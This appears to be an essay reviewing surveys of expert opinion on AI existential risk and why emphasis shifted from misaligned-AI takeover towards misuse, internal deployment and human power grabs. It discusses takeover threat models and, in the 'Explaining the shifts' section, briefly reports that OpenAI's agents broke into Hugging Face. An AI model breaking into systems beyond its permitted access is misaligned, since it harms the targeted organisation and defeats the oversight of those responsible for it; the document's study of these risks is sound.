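The *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) is the closest thing to a baseline. It went to 135 researchers at safety and governance organisations in August 2020, and 75 replied. Respondents had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimate how likely each of five scenarios was to have been the cause. The five were Bostrom's single hostile superintelligence, Christiano's two routes to failure, a war made worse by AI, and misuse.

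Respondents disagreed about how likely each scenario was, but the median answers were similar, at between 10% and 12.5% for each scenario and 20% for "other scenarios". For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70% or more, while most people thought several of the others were improbable. The median confidence rating was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

The median respondent gave the three scenarios about misaligned AI a combined probability of 50%. This is higher than the sum of the three separate medians because medians don't add up as averages do. So even in 2020, safety researchers put about half of the danger somewhere other than misaligned AI. In the same survey, 69% said they had lowered their estimate for Bostrom's scenario since their first year in the field, which is the best evidence that individuals had changed their minds. Some of them may only have decided that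 another catastrophe would probably happen first.

Clarke and colleagues warned that their scenarios overlapped and that readers should treat the results only as "signposts". They also did not ask where the dangerous system would run. Several of their scenarios could begin either inside a company or after a release, so the results give no baseline for concern about internal deployment.

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) provides partial evidence. It surveyed experts from AI companies, universities and civil society on 50 statements about what AGI developers should do, and 51 of the 92 people invited replied. Nearly all (98%) agreed that developers should assess a powerful model's risks before deploying it. The statement that developers should treat internal deployment much like external deployment, with a risk assessment first,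 ranked 45th of the 50. Respondents still agreed with it on average, so the idea was already familiar and fairly popular nearly two years before METR and Apollo Research made their case. Support for it was much less enthusiastic than for checks before release.

For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), Euan McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts. Many thought takeover by misaligned AI was the main threat, but McLean found more opposition to this view than expected. The interviews are useful as an impression of expert opinion, but the sample was too small and the conversations too open-ended to measure it.

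The most recent survey results come from February 2026, when 59 leading people in existential risk work answered questions before a private summit. Of these, 43 said the community should direct more effort to the danger of people using AI to take over. On average, the respondents leaned very slightly towards directing less effort to takeover by misaligned AI.

The organisers asked about extra resources, not the size of each danger, so this doesn't necessarily show a move away from the older fear. Someone who thinks misaligned AI is the greatest threat could still say that enough people already work on it. One respondent wanted less effort on AI-enabled bioterrorism because security agencies would probably deal with it. A critic objected that the organisers had chosen attendees who broadly shared an outlook, and had circulated memos urging more attention to human takeover. The organisers replied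 that many people had probably answered before reading the memos.

Because none of these later surveys repeats the 2020 question, they can't show whether fear of misaligned AI has risen or fallen. Together, the surveys show that safety researchers have disagreed about the source of the danger since at least 2020, and that the leaders among them now want more work on seizures of power by people.

### AI researchers at large

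Most people who build or study AI do not belong to the AI safety community, and their worries are different. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed answers they had collected in June and July 2024 from 4,260 people who had recently written papers on AI. One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

No single worry dominated. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by incorrect or inappropriate use (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and job losses (7.1%). Alignment and control came to 4.0%, concentration of power to 3.9% and existential risk to 3%. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a "normal" technology in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. The answers support this only in part, because the question recorded only each person's top worry. A researcher who thought there was a 5% chance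 of human extinction but worried more about propaganda would not be counted in the 3%.

Earlier surveys mostly asked how likely a catastrophe was, not how it would happen. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, people in the philosophy of AI and similar fields gave it about a 20% chance in a survey from 2012 to 2014, while technical researchers gave it about 7%. The post also includes the caveat that people who find the subject silly may not bother to reply.

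Researchers who work on automating AI research are much more worried about it. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025, mostly from leading AI companies and universities. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the systems best at coding and research for their own use.

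The second figure depends on how one counts. Only 20 people clearly answered a narrower question, whether companies would publicly release models that could speed up AI research. Ten expected companies to keep them internal, four expected a release, and six thought it would vary. Those who expected secrecy mostly said a release would help competitors or use up scarce computing power, while those who expected a release pointed to the need for revenue. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, some because they had written about self-improving AI, so the high level of concern probably doesn't extend to the whole profession.

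Two broader panels put misuse near the top. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025, letting them see one another's reasons and revise their answers. The panel included people from banks and other large companies, universities and governments, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Each expert chose three top concerns from 24 risks. Weapons and cyberattacks were among the choices of 26.8% of them, and the centralisation of power was among those of 23.5%.

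The experts also estimated the chance that each risk would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody took further precautions. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to something like democracy. They gave weapons and cyberattacks 21%, and misalignment about 17%. They gave the highest estimate, 21.5%, to AI "possessing dangerous capabilities", a category that includes harm from misuse, misalignment and accidents. Because that category combines several causes, the results are a poor guide to which one worries experts most, and the gap between 21% and 17% is too small to conclude much from.

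The other panel answered in May and June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert saw a 62% chance of an AI-driven event killing at least 50 people or costing $100 billion by 2050. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduced into vital infrastructure, and less often mentioned deliberate use of AI as a weapon. Fifty deaths is far short of human extinction, so the forecast covers the kind of harm that Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind as well as the kind that Bostrom does.

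### Whose views reach the public record

The published record of opinion comes mostly from AI companies and English-language forums. Companies can pay people to write long safety plans, which naturally focus on dangers the companies can do something about. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind, for instance, left structural risks out of their plan, so counting its pages would give the wrong idea of which risks they considered large.

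Surveys correct only some of this. O'Donovan and colleagues complain that a few powerful voices dominate the public debate, but their own survey was in English and went to people who publish in English. Only 8% of respondents who gave a country worked in China.

People are also more likely to remember documents that later events made important. METR's 2025 post on internal deployment now looks like a turning point, but few people remember that 51 experts had considered much the same idea in 2023. A history based on the famous texts will make each view seem to have emerged more suddenly than it did.

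Self-selection also makes agreement among specialists weaker evidence than it looks. People who find the first argument they hear unconvincing tend to go and work on something else, a point made in one forum discussion. Those who stay long enough to learn all the arguments are therefore mostly people who already found some of them persuasive. This would happen whether or not the arguments were sound.

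### Different arguments, same conclusion

In *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019), Tom Adamczewski, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, identified three claims in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*: misalignment is the source of the danger, AI ability will jump suddenly, and an existential catastrophe is therefore likely.

Christiano and Katja Grace, another AI safety researcher, later dropped the sudden jump but still saw misalignment as the source of danger. Adamczewski thought they left it unclear whether the resulting harm would count as existential. Other writers turned to misuse, war between great powers, or competition that gradually wears away human values. These dangers don't require a sudden jump, but Adamczewski thought they were rarely existential in scale.

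His main complaint was that people had worked out the newer arguments in much less detail. Rohin Shah, in a summary of the study, picked out two gaps. If AI improves gradually, why wouldn't developers fix misalignment while systems were still weak? And why are misuse, war and competition special problems of AI, when any important technology might cause them? Shah answered the first question by suggesting that early faults might be obvious but hard to fix, and that people might keep a slightly misaligned system because it was still useful enough.

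The complaint has less force now that Kulveit and colleagues have set out the argument about competition premise by premise, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar have done the same for coups. Both groups answer Shah's second question by arguing that AI could replace workers and soldiers, though neither has shown that the outcome it describes is likely.

In forum discussions from around the same time, people disputed whether all this should make anyone less confident that AI is dangerous. One researcher, then new to the field, thought it should, a little, because either the original authors had changed their minds or newcomers had joined because of the old arguments and then found them inadequate. Learning how often this had happened lowered the researcher's opinion of the old arguments from "absolutely incredible" to "very very good". Another participant argued more strongly that if the old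 case had been convincing, newcomers would have refined it instead of needing a new one.

Others replied that arguments change in every healthy field, so only *more* change than expected should count against this one. A problem discovered in 2019 doesn't make a book from 2014 wrong. One person also suggested that progress in AI had made an old premise unnecessary. Early writers assumed that an AI would have to improve itself because people could never build so many abilities directly. Once engineers were building impressive abilities one after another, the argument no longer depended on self-improvement.

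Both sides are partly right. Suppose someone gives Bostrom's scenario a 10% chance, then lowers it to 3% and adds a new, independent danger at 5%. The total is 1 − (0.97 × 0.95), or about 8%. The new argument is a reason for concern, but the person should still be somewhat less worried than before. If the new danger had been 10%, the total would have risen to about 13%. Whether overall concern should rise or fall depends on how much probability the old argument lost and how strong the new one is on its own.

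The physicist Michael Nielsen makes a new argument that doesn't depend on an AI going rogue. In *ASI existential risk*, he argues that the basic danger is the power that superintelligence would provide, along with easier access to dangerous technologies. He thinks people who find a rogue AI implausible have wrongly dismissed the whole risk. If he is right, even a perfect solution to misalignment would leave much of the danger in place.

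That suggests a problem with changing arguments that participants in the forum dispute mostly missed. Two people can agree that AI might end in catastrophe but need opposite policies to prevent it, because one fears that a model will be stolen and the other fears the company guarding it. A campaigner who switches from one argument to the other should also reconsider which policy to support.

### Explaining the shifts

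People have offered at least six explanations for why the emphasis changed. Each would leave somewhat different traces.

| Explanation | What would set it apart from the others |
|---|---|
| New abilities | Concern rises soon after models gain a particular ability, and among people with different employers |
| Incidents | Concern rises after an event and was low before it |
| Expected dates for advanced AI | At any one time, people who expect it soon have different priorities from people who don't |
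| What policymakers would accept | The same people stress different dangers in public and in private |
| Company interests | Company staff differ from equally well-informed outsiders, in ways that suit the company |
| Newcomers | The average view changes while individuals' views stay the same |

New model abilities best explain the changes within the study of misuse. Researchers worried about fake news once models could write passable prose, about biological misuse once chatbots could answer scientific questions, and about hacking once Claude Mythos Preview could write exploits. New abilities explain much less of the concern about internal deployment, because Stix and colleagues were mostly writing about systems that nobody had built yet.

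**Incidents** cannot have been the original cause of that concern, because METR, Apollo and the AI Futures Project all published more than a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in may well have convinced a wider audience. In *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, the think tank IST's survey of national security leaders, lead author Mariami Tkeshelashvili said the recent incidents came after the survey closed but would surely have influenced the results. That is a reasonable guess. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also finished a month before the break-in, so asking its members the same questions again would be a good test of whether the break-in changed opinion.

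The February 2026 survey has some direct evidence that **expected dates** for AGI affected opinion. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on addressing misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards spending less. Both groups had seen the same models and news, so these can't explain the difference. But the cause could run the other way, if people who already fear AI are quicker to believe that it is close. Expected dates were also only weakly correlated with estimates of existential risk (−0.25), accounting for about 6% of the variation.

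Amodei told senators in 2023 that misuse was a more practical place for them to start than loss of control, the clearest case of tailoring a message to what policymakers would accept. Trump's order of June 2026, which deals only with hacking, suggests that Amodei had judged politicians' interests well. The same motive may now favour human takeover. One respondent in February 2026 wanted more work on it partly because politicians and the public might find it easier to understand. This motive explains what people choose to say in public, and perhaps what they choose to work on. Finding out whether it also changes what they believe would require comparing their public statements with their anonymous answers, and no published study seems to have done so.

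Critics outside the community put more weight on company interests. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) argues that ideas about superintelligence and the distant future attract outsized resources because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions and ideology. Field and colleagues found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at leading companies. The difference could reflect company interests, but company researchers also see unreleased models, and people who already expect explosive growth may be keener to join those companies.

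Other evidence goes against a simple version of the criticism. In the 2023 survey, company staff agreed with the proposed safety practices more than academics did, although agreeing anonymously committed them to nothing. The argument about internal deployment came largely from outside groups, and acting on it would restrict companies more than release tests do. Commercial interest better explains which rules companies adopted than which dangers researchers noticed.

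A commenter replying to Adamczewski offered the **newcomers** explanation. Many people in 2010 must have thought that the main risk was bad people using AI, the commenter said, but the community now counts them as members. This very likely explains part of the shift, because the field has since taken in evaluators, security experts and policy analysts. It can't explain all of it, because individuals also changed their minds. The 69% who had lowered their estimate for Bostrom's scenario were reporting changes in their own views, and Kokotajlo gave up his old preference for secrecy without leaving the field.

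The spread of concern about automated research shows how hard these causes are to separate. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has about 21 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist and staff of Anthropic and Microsoft. It appeared in September 2026, after a year in which models had become much better and two months after the break-in. Some of its authors had warned about AI for years, while others work for companies with a stake in the answer. The concern has clearly reached well beyond the safety community, but we can't tell from the author list what persuaded each person.

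The available evidence suggests that researchers turned towards internal deployment mostly because they expected AI to do AI research soon. Their turn towards misuse seems to owe more to what models could already do and to which concerns governments were willing to hear. They began moving away from Bostrom's single-project scenario earlier, and this is the only one of the three shifts for which a survey recorded researchers saying they had changed their own minds.
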